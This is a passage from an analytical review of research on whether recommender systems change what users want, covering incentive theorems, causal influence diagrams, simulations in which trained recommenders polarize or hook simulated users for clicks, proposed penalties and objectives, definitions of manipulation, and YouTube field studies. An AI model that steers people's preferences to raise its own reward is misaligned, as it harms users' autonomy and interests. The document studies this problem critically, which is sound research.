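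Companies do measure outcomes over long periods. *Improving the Estimation of Lifetime Effects in A/B Testing via Treatment Locality* (2024) describes a shift from measuring immediate outcomes to long-term effects on customers. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live test of a new recommender built to maximize the minutes people spent on a newly released show in the 60 days after seeing it recommended. It used partial results as they arrived instead of waiting the full 60 days, and it gave less exposure to the shows that held people's attention least.

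Real tests are also harder to interpret than the example. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that the competing programs usually learn from a common pool of data, which biases the comparison. In the example, users who saw B ten times clicked it 78% of the time on average. If the accurate program trains on those records and ignores how often each user had already seen B, it will estimate B's chance of a click at 78% and start showing it too. The test may then find little difference between the programs, even though both now change their users while optimizing only for the next click.

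### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general version of the ten-round result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their theorem concerns a user with two possible states of mind, whom the system can move from the first to the second but not back. If the best long-run average reward after the move is higher than the best without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy moves her. In the ten-round example, the system loses 0.1 clicks in each of the three rounds it spends giving her the taste for B, then gains an extra 0.3 in every later round, so it recovers the loss in the fourth.

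This might suggest keeping recommenders myopic, but some harmful influence pays off immediately. Suppose the recommender also has a clickbait item, C. The user clicks it 70% of the time, but after seeing it three times she loses faith in the recommender and clicks whatever it offers only 30% of the time. The expected clicks from showing the same item every time are then:

| Rounds counted | A | B (acquired taste) | C (clickbait) |
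|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

Lengthening the horizon from three rounds to five removes the reason to show clickbait but creates a reason to change her taste. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They add that a longer horizon lets training discover kinds of influence that take many steps. They conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and extend the analysis to language models trained on user feedback.

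### Reading an incentive from a diagram

The numbers in these examples are invented, and designers rarely know the real ones. They can look for incentives without those numbers by drawing causal influence diagrams, like the one that distinguished influencing a user's opinion from having an incentive to control it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) set out an early version of the method, and Everitt and colleagues later contributed its main theorem. In these diagrams, a square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for everything else, such as the user's opinion.

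Their test for an incentive to control the user's opinion applies equally to anything else, *X*, that a system might affect. The system has what they call an instrumental control incentive over *X* if there is some decision *d* for which

E[*U*<sub>*X*(*d*)</sub>] ≠ E[*U*]

under every optimal policy. *U* is the total reward, and *X*(*d*) is the value *X* would have had if the system had made decision *d*. On the left, *d* changes *X* and nothing else. In the ten-round example the optimal policy is to show B every time, which earns 7.8 clicks. Let *X* be the user's taste and *d* the decision to show A every time. The left side is then the number of clicks B would get from a user whose taste had developed as if she had seen only A, which is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The two sides differ, so the system has an incentive to control her taste.

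The theorem is that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the reward. If there is no path, designers can rule the incentive out whatever the numbers are. A path means that the incentive exists for some numbers, but perhaps not for the real ones. When the system counts four rounds, for instance, the path still runs through the user's taste, but the system gains nothing from changing it because always showing A is as good as any alternative. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires designers to know what causes what.

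They also use the diagram to redesign the recommender. Designers could reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made, rather than for real clicks. Over ten rounds, A would then earn 6 predicted clicks and B would earn 5, so the system would show A. This works only if the separate model describes the original user. If its training records come from people who had already seen B many times, it will overestimate how often the original user would click B, and the system will show B again.

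An incentive in this sense is a fact about optimal policies. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from intention, which depends on why a system has its policy. Researchers therefore need an experiment to find out whether a recommender learns to act on an incentive.

### When a learner finds the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran some of the first tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's input data, including its users, that the system's own behaviour causes. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from it otherwise. A learner *pursues* the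 incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the ten-round example, the incentive to show B is present throughout. It is hidden from a program that correctly predicts the next click, but a ten-round A/B test reveals it.

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive just because the task is too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that any learner should pursue an incentive revealed to it. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier.

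The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that optimizes only for the present round should always defect, which is what the designers want in this test.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, much like a company running one A/B test after another. The scoring had not changed, and each program still learned only from its immediate results. Yet with large populations and frequent selection, the programs often failed the tests by making the false prediction or cooperating with their future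 selves.

Selection over a longer period explains part of this, but the programs also cooperated when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, and is now receiving the reward for that earlier move. Selection credits the reward to the present move instead, much as B gets credit for a 78% click rate that only practised viewers produce.

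The same confusion can arise without selection. The researchers ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, with no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the program still settled on mostly cooperating. The result is fragile, because without an artificial starting memory the program always learned to defect. But it shows that setting a learner's horizon to one step doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

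Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a change it makes goes to another program. In the unit tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour, cooperation, almost to the level of ordinary learners. But with ten programs and selection after every round, the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

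The researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system puts a topic at the top of the page for one type of user, that type becomes more interested in it, and users with a stronger interest in the top article become more likely to return. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of user types changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

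More accurate recommendations might cause more drift by themselves, because they show people their favourite topics more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared systems at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, users changed less under population-based training than under ordinary training, and above 60% they changed more. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. I think time could explain some of this pattern, because users drift at every step, and population-based training passes quickly through low accuracy and then spends longer at high accuracy.

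Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in the recommender. The copies of the environment start with identical users but diverge, so a program that moves between them serves a different audience each time, and the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next.

### User tampering

Most researchers build long-horizon recommenders without population-based training. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied the more common approach, in which a single system learns from the rewards that follow its recommendations.

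The argument begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A realistic diagram therefore needs a node for interests that the system can't observe. Recommendations can affect those interests, which affect later clicks, so the diagram has a path from the recommendation through the user's interests to the reward.

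Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if a system can raise its expected reward by influencing those hidden interests. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A similar comparison would establish learned exploitation on a real platform.

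They demonstrated it with simulated users who each receive 30 political posts from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance for either of the others. Each right-wing post she receives raises her chance of clicking left-wing posts, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule, in simplified form, on studies that found exposure to opposing views on social media can polarize people.

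Always showing her left-wing posts without polarizing her would earn 12 expected clicks. If, say, eight right-wing posts were enough to bring her to the ceiling, showing those first would earn 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing posts that followed would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A Q-learning system that valued later rewards found a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing posts to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing posts, which she rarely clicked. In the second half it showed her the left-wing posts she now wanted. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist, whom it could not polarize, what he liked. The pattern also appeared with users who were not in its training.

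The right-wing posts are the strongest evidence of exploitation, because the system gave up immediate clicks to show them after it had already identified which side she was on. A myopic system would not do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern and don't report training the comparison system in their own definition, but I find it hard to think of another explanation.

They also report similar rewards from a crude rule that recommends ten posts at random and then sticks to whichever source has done best. They take this as a sign that safer policies could do about as well. But about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarizes its users a little and gains reward from doing so. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would lose if it didn't change its users' politics.

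### Penalizing unwanted shifts

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to detect such changes before a company releases a recommender. They trained a model on past records of what each user saw and chose. The model estimates the user's preferences at the next step and uses a fixed formula to convert them into the probability of each choice. Training adjusts these estimates until they fit the choices users made. The company can then run a new recommender on the model to estimate how it would change users' preferences.

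Someone still has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues do this indirectly, by naming a few "safe shifts" that they regard as fairly harmless and treating large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another, which they call the natural shift, is how her preferences would develop if recommendations were random. They then estimate how much she would have valued the items she chose if her preferences had followed each safe shift. Their penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three scores, based on her actual preferences, her initial ones and those she would have had under the natural shift.

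They tested this on simulated users whose choices are more predictable when they have some preferences than when they have others. The formula for choices gives a sense of how much this can matter. Suppose a list contains two equally common items, worth 1 and 0 to the user. At the lower setting for predictability she picks the better item 73% of the time, and at the higher setting 98%. A system that moves her to the more predictable region gains engagement without finding her better items, as in Russell's argument. The average scores were:

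| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but its users' choices would have had no value by their original preferences. Adding the penalty lowered engagement and made the choices more valuable by those preferences. This was partly to be expected, since training maximized the same scores that the table reports. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily, and it leaves the penalized long-horizon system with less engagement than the plain myopic one.

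More impressively, the method worked almost as well when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The learned model also ranked the systems correctly, but a company relying on it to detect harm would have underestimated the damage. The model gave the unpenalized long-horizon system a score of 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09.

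The choice of safe shift matters as much as the model. In the example with items A and B, a random recommender would show B three times within about six rounds, so the taste for B would count as natural and the penalty would do little to discourage it. On a platform with millions of videos, a random recommender would almost never show B, so the same taste would count as induced by the system. Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the natural baseline because using it means giving up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway. They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks rewarding influence people would not want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing.

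### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* tries to stop a system from using people's preferences as a means, without penalizing changes in them. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for that part and easy to harm it deliberately. The system then earns credit only for effects on its reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

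The paper's example is a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay put whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short route. Similarly, a recommender with this objective would get no credit for giving a user a taste for B, but it would show her B if a friend had already given her that taste.

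To calculate this, designers need to estimate how the user's preferences would have developed without the system's influence. They can assume her preferences stay fixed, assume a typical pattern of change, or simulate what would happen under some trusted policy. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate beyond a single step, because nobody can observe how a person would respond to ten recommendations if those recommendations had not affected her.

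*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* applied all three to the toy news recommender of Krueger and colleagues. Each reduced the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than the original comparison that the system had been exploiting its users, because the new version differed only in not being rewarded for changing them. None stopped the drift, because people in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see, and any accurate recommender keeps showing them their favourites. The rerun also helps explain why context swapping had failed. Swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced drift, but it eventually made the predictions more accurate and the drift larger.

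### Who decides how the simulated user responds

In all of these simulations, as in the earlier models of feedback loops, the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. Krueger and colleagues stress that shift occurs in their recommender "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The experiments show that such an incentive can exist and that systems trained with standard methods can learn to exploit it, but they do not show that any deployed product has done so.

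The rules even contradict each other. In the toy news recommender, showing people a topic makes them like it more, whereas in the user tampering experiment, showing people the other side's posts makes them like their own side more. Under the news recommender's rule, a system that had learned to polarize left-wing users with right-wing posts would instead turn them into readers of right-wing news. A real system could learn whichever rule its users followed, but only if the effect were large enough to detect. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, which would make the effect smaller.

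The simulations also reduce a person's preferences to her current choices. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes passing wants from goals, identity and values, and a simulated user who clicks more often on B may have changed only her passing wants.

Some recent simulations use a language model to play the user, so researchers don't have to write a rule for how the user's preferences change. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed fifty simulated users only action and horror films. The users rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Their ratings of the two genres tended to rise, particularly after more than 20 pages, while very different genres generally received lower ratings. The researchers believe this successfully reproduces the way exposure increases liking in people. But a language model may instead infer from a long history of horror films that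 it is supposed to play a horror fan.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers changed simulated users from low to high activity without changing their stated preferences. The more active users kept watching as the recommendations became less relevant, apparently because the model had to make their choices consistent with heavy browsing. Anyone looking only at what they watched might have concluded that their tastes had broadened.

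*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes a worse problem, in which two simulated users who begin with the same description can turn into different people when they meet different systems. If one reports more satisfaction, that user's system may be better, or the language model may have drifted into playing someone who is easier to please. In a study of whether recommenders make people easier to please, this drift would look the same as a real effect. The researchers check for drift with characteristics that no system could alter, such as the user's race, and find signs of it in several major families of models. Giving the model more detail about each user at the start reduces the drift.

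Other recent work avoids the difficulty by measuring something else. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses simulated users with memories to compare newer and older kinds of recommender, but it measures the variety of what users see and how narrow the recommender's internal codes become. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checks its simulated users against the results of 55 real experiments on food recommendations, which makes them much better grounded than users that follow a handwritten rule. However, its users' preferences don't yet change in lasting ways. The paper leaves that for later work and says it matters most when engineers use a simulator to train systems that influence people over time.

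## Whether the communities make the same claim

Lanier feared that people would shrink to fit a program that had nothing to gain from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender that polarized its simulated users because polarized users clicked more. The phrase "algorithms change what users want" covers both, but the two differ on what changes, why it changes and who is to blame. The other groups differ too:

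| Who | What changes in the user | What drives the change | Who is harmed | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier, 1995 | Self-image, and then behaviour | The user's deference to the program | The user | Influence |
| Pariser and Tufekci | Interests, identity, political taste | Repeated exposure, which suits firms that sell attention | Readers and viewers | Influence and, less firmly, incentive |
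| Harris, from 2019 | Attention, habits, predictability | Competition for attention | Users, especially the young | Influence and incentive |
| Recommender researchers | Ratings; strength of interest | Displayed predictions; retraining on the system's own output | Users, and the quality of the data | Influence, often only in models |
| Fairness researchers | Behaviour, whether or not wants change | Acting on predictions; market power | People who can't avoid the system | Influence on behaviour; incentive to steer |
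| Russell | Preferences, which become more predictable or easier to satisfy; political views | Maximizing a badly chosen objective | Users and democracies | All three |
| Researchers with simulated users | Simulated preferences | Long-horizon training, or repeated selection of programs | Nobody yet | Incentive and learned exploitation, in simulation |

Most of these positions share three claims: a system optimizes a proxy such as clicks, its outputs affect the data or rewards that shape what it does next, and its users can be influenced. Exceptions include Lanier's argument, which needs no proxy, and the predictive policing model, in which crime rates never change. The three claims together do not imply that a system learns to exploit its users, or even that it has an incentive to do so.

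The feedback loop also closes at a different point in each account. For recommender researchers, it closes when a system retrains on clicks that it influenced. For Harris, it closes when a company keeps whichever design holds attention best, and for Russell, when the learning algorithm receives reward. Fixing one loop can leave another in place. If engineers corrected the training data for the effect of an item's position on the page, the recommender would model its users more accurately, and a system that optimizes over a long horizon could use that accuracy to change them.

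### Outcomes that move in opposite directions

In slides for a workshop on AI safety, Franklin (2022) argues that recommending a narrow selection of content makes users more predictable, which suits a system's owners even if nobody intended it. This argument links narrow taste to predictability and predictability to profit, but the outcomes that worry people don't always occur together.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender showed left-wing users a series of right-wing posts, which made those users more left-wing. A researcher who measured only the variety of their political reading would have seen it increase and recorded an improvement, even though their politics had become more extreme.

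On real platforms, someone worried about hostility and someone worried about filter bubbles could want opposite changes to the same feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a ranking by what users said they wanted to see. The engagement-based ranking selected more tweets that were emotional, partisan or hostile to the other side, but the stated-preference ranking might have shown people more content that reinforced their existing beliefs. Stanford HAI reports the same concern about a browser extension that re-ranks X by users' stated values, which could merely echo their tastes. These findings are about what users see, not whether it changes their preferences.

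People can also become addicted without becoming easier to satisfy. A viewer who needs ever longer sessions to get the same enjoyment has become harder to satisfy. This change raises the score of a recommender that maximizes hours watched but lowers the score of one that maximizes enjoyment per video. Evidence of compulsive viewing therefore gives little support to the claim that recommenders make people easier to please.

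### Four standards for an unwelcome change

People who agree about what has changed may still disagree about whether the change is bad. Suppose a recommender starts showing opera to a woman who finds it dull, and a year later she loves it. It also starts showing clips of slot-machine jackpots to a man who used to watch football, and a year later he watches them for two hours a night. Most people would welcome her change and regret his, so a good standard for judging such changes should distinguish the two.

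One standard compares how each user changed with how they would have changed without the system. It flags both users, since neither would have ended up where they did without the system. Carroll and colleagues applied this standard in 2022 when they treated drift under random recommendations as a "safe shift". They accept that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, and they treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

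The standard can also approve the wrong change. If the man's friends would have drawn him into gambling anyway, his new taste passes, while a recommender that distracted him with something better would be flagged. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient for cases such as addiction. It is also unclear what "without the system" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention as possibilities a random feed, a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all.

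*Constructive Alignment* proposes to limit both how far and how fast a system moves people from a baseline, which might catch a sudden obsession but allow a slowly acquired taste. Its formulas don't quite do this. They measure the gap between a person's expected preferences and the baseline at each step, then cap both the gap and the running total of the gaps. The cap on the gap applies however slowly the person changes, and the total keeps growing after the person has stopped changing. If the opera lover's gap settles at 0.5 and her total allowance is 10, she will use it up in 20 steps just by continuing to love opera. Capping how much the gap can grow per step would come closer to limiting speed.

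Another standard is what the users wanted beforehand. This also flags both cases, because she would have turned down opera and he would have turned down slot machines. Its advantage is that approval produced by a change can't be used to justify that change. But it ties people to whatever they wanted when the system first measured them. If the man had joined the platform after he took up gambling, his earlier wishes would count in favour of more jackpots.

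Granting an earlier wish can make someone miserable. In a 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Later endorsement gives the expected answer for the opera lover, who is glad that she changed. For the gambling viewer, the answer depends on when he is asked. He may be delighted after three months and appalled after two years, when he has added up his losses. *Constructive Alignment* includes later endorsement among its conditions and accepts that the answer depends on when the person is asked.

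A more serious problem is that the system may have produced the endorsement. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's health worries satisfies them more than encouraging good habits. It soothes hers, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She approves of the result, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

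The last standard is what people want to want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* calls these wishes meta-preferences, and Ashton and Franklin illustrate them with one author's dislike of mushrooms and desire to like them more. If the woman had likewise wanted to like opera, the recommender's change to her taste is welcome. If the man enjoys the jackpot clips but wishes he didn't, the clips are a guilty pleasure, in Ashton and Franklin's term, and the change is unwelcome even while he keeps watching. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by listening to it, but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages.

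This standard handles the two users best if they have the relevant wishes, but many people have never considered whether they want to like opera, and some men would love to be gamblers. The strength of the wish also matters. A woman who vaguely wishes she enjoyed opera but hates it shouldn't have to sit through more, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* warns that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they admit that a recommender could try to change those too.

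Platforms could at least ask users what they want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta might ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account, though they note that a platform's interests can conflict with a user's. The gambling viewer, for example, might well ask for less time.

The communities don't share a standard for judging these changes either. Harris's early complaint, that products make people act against their better judgment, is close to an appeal to meta-preferences (preferences about what to prefer), which Russell also favours. Dean and Morgenstern tried to keep users' tastes close to where they started. Lanier's objection would apply even if the user had wanted the change and was glad of it, because a person can be content to become a lesser being.

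Chatbot researchers face the same choice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for replies that alter users' moral judgments in ways that don't reflect their "authentic values". *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" preference changes, which an AI should ideally follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. Applying "authentic" or "legitimate" to the gambling viewer requires deciding which version of him gets to judge.

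### Four features of manipulation

The word "manipulation" makes the communities sound more alike than they are. Adomavicius and colleagues used it for the effect of showing people inflated ratings. In research on strategic behaviour, which overlaps with the work on performative prediction, it usually means people gaming the algorithm rather than the algorithm influencing people. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues tried to clarify the term by describing possible definitions using four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

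An incentive to manipulate users is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on the incentive, and an untrained system, which has none, could by a fluke show the gambling viewer exactly the videos that would hook him.

*Intent* is meant to exclude such flukes. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. On this view, a recommender that briefly shows jackpot clips to random users to see who likes them does not intend to hook anyone. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and several proposed tests require knowing what the system expects its actions to cause, which is hard to determine from a modern model's internals.

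*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If he knows about the influence and agrees to it, they call it persuasion, and if he knows but doesn't agree, coercion. These categories don't fit the gambling viewer if he knows the feed is trying to hook him, resents it and keeps watching. He would count as coerced, but elsewhere in the paper they cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and he can still close the app. Ashton and Franklin avoid the problem by holding that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. Covertness is also hard to test, because asking people whether a system has influenced them may prompt them to answer yes.

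Defining *harm* raises the disagreement over standards again. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, and people disagree about whether that harms anyone. Some researchers, including Kasirzadeh and Evans, avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues object, that definition would also cover a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises, since its purpose is to change what students know.

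Technology critics mostly point to covertness and harm, while the researchers who run simulations mostly point to incentives and to behaviour that looks intentional. Both might say that the feed manipulated the gambling viewer, but they would need different evidence. The critics could support their claim by proving that he didn't understand the feed and lost his savings, but this wouldn't show that the system had learned to exploit him. For the simulation researchers, proof that the system gave up clicks early on to hook him later would support the claim even if he lost no money.

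### Eight objectives for a changing user

Carroll and colleagues removed most of the practical obstacles in 2024 by assuming that designers know how much a user values every action in every state of mind, and how each action will change him. They then asked what the system should maximize. A standard objective adds up the value of each action,

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R<sub>θ</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>*),

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action at time *t* and *θ* is the state of mind from which to judge it. If the user never changes, there is only one *θ*. Otherwise, someone has to choose.

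In the main example, a man assigns a value of 10 to each round in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each round in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them once converts him, and he then assigns 100 to rounds with conspiracy theories and −100 to rounds without. If the system later leaves him alone for a round, he returns to his original values.

Over three rounds, leaving him alone scores 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if he judges each round as it happens, 300 if his final self judges all three, and −300 if his original self does. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

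| Objective | Who judges | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Converts the man if there are at least three rounds |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Converts him even in a single round |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Keeps him converted if he starts that way; makes the would-be poet miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user as he would have been without the system | Also makes the poet miserable; gives up on improving on what would have happened anyway |
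| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user now, for the next step only | Can still favour clickbait; can't plan useful help |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of the user the designers consider correct | Designers have to pick one; picking the ambitious poet still makes him miserable |
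| ParetoUD | Every version of the user | Often permits nothing but inaction |

The real-time objective is closest to a long-horizon recommender's, which counts each click when it happens. The initial-reward objective gives no credit for changed preferences, which seems safer, but it can also ignore the damage from those changes. In the earlier clickbait example, ten rounds of clickbait are worth 7 clicks under the user's initial preferences, and ten rounds of the ordinary item A are worth 6. The system therefore shows clickbait, although it will get only 4.2 clicks because she loses faith in it. The proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that the original user would have made has the same weakness.

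Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability). A policy qualifies only if every version of the user that the system could produce rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In the conspiracy example, the original man rates conversion at −300 and inaction at 30, so the system does nothing. They say that if no action qualifies, designers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all.

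Carroll and colleagues also argue that no general formula may be able to give the right answer. They describe a tired woman on her couch whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when tired and wants them once she has energy. The numbers are exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge her and would not want the recommender to convert the man. The opera lover and the gambling viewer could share those numbers too, so a formula that uses only those numbers would have to treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate such cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant. They suggest, among other additions, letting people rate the changes in themselves, which would put meta-preferences into the formula.

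*Constructive Alignment* calls ParetoUD highly conservative and adds other kinds of information. It would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it changes them. One restricts conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper commitments, which would count against the jackpot clips if the man is saving for his children. Another forbids making people's factual beliefs less accurate. Clips that show only the wins are likely to mislead him about the odds, whereas a love of opera doesn't depend on a mistake. These limits distinguish the two users better than any of the eight objectives, but showing the clips to a man who knows the odds exactly and has stopped caring about his savings would violate neither limit.

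## What field studies show about users' preferences

Simulated users' preferences change because researchers write a rule that makes them change. To find out whether real users' preferences change too, researchers have studied people on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, X and a Chinese short-video app. Most of this work concerns politics, the subject of Tufekci's and Russell's most alarming claims.

### Who watches extreme videos on YouTube

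Some early evidence supported Tufekci's suspicion. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) analyzed more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels, ranging from mainstream media to the "Alt-right". They found that commenters consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. But people whose views were becoming more extreme for reasons other than YouTube's recommendations would show the same pattern of commenting.

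Audits of what YouTube recommends have disagreed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another of 800 political channels that found the system favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos. These audits show only what YouTube offers people, not whether it changes what they want.

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, covering YouTube and the rest of the web. They reasoned that if recommendations were drawing people towards far-right videos, those videos should become more common late in a viewing session, after the recommender has had more chances to steer. In long sessions, far-right videos were instead slightly more common near the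 start. People who mostly watched right-wing or far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right news elsewhere. Only 36% of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video, while 41% came from links outside YouTube.

The researchers concluded that political viewing on YouTube mostly reflects people's tastes across the whole web. According to this demand-side explanation, viewers already want extreme videos, and the recommender at most helps them find these videos.

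Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone YouTube had radicalized would probably start reading far-right websites too, so similar tastes on and off the platform don't show which came first. A taste that takes months to develop would not show up as drift within one evening. The 36% figure excludes another 8% of far-right views that began on YouTube's homepage, which also recommends videos.

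The size of the far-right audience is more informative. It was about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016. If the recommender had been radicalizing large numbers of people, this audience should have grown. But far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, so a small, stable audience was watching more of them. Recommendations that strengthened existing tastes without creating new ones would produce this pattern, but so would an increase in the number or quality of far-right videos.

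*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) reports on 1,181 Americans who, in the second half of 2020, installed a browser extension that recorded the videos YouTube recommended to them as well as those they watched, for a median of 133 days. Most of the viewing of extremist and "alternative" channels came from a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment, many of whom already subscribed to the channels. Only 3% of the participants who subscribed to none of these channels watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

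The survey company had measured resentment in about three quarters of the participants in 2018, two years before the researchers recorded their viewing. The videos they watched in 2020 therefore probably didn't cause the resentment, but earlier videos might have. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote less borderline content, and Chen and colleagues warn that the people most susceptible may have been radicalized before then. The far-right audience did not grow in the browsing records from 2016 to 2019, which makes it less likely that this happened to large numbers of people.

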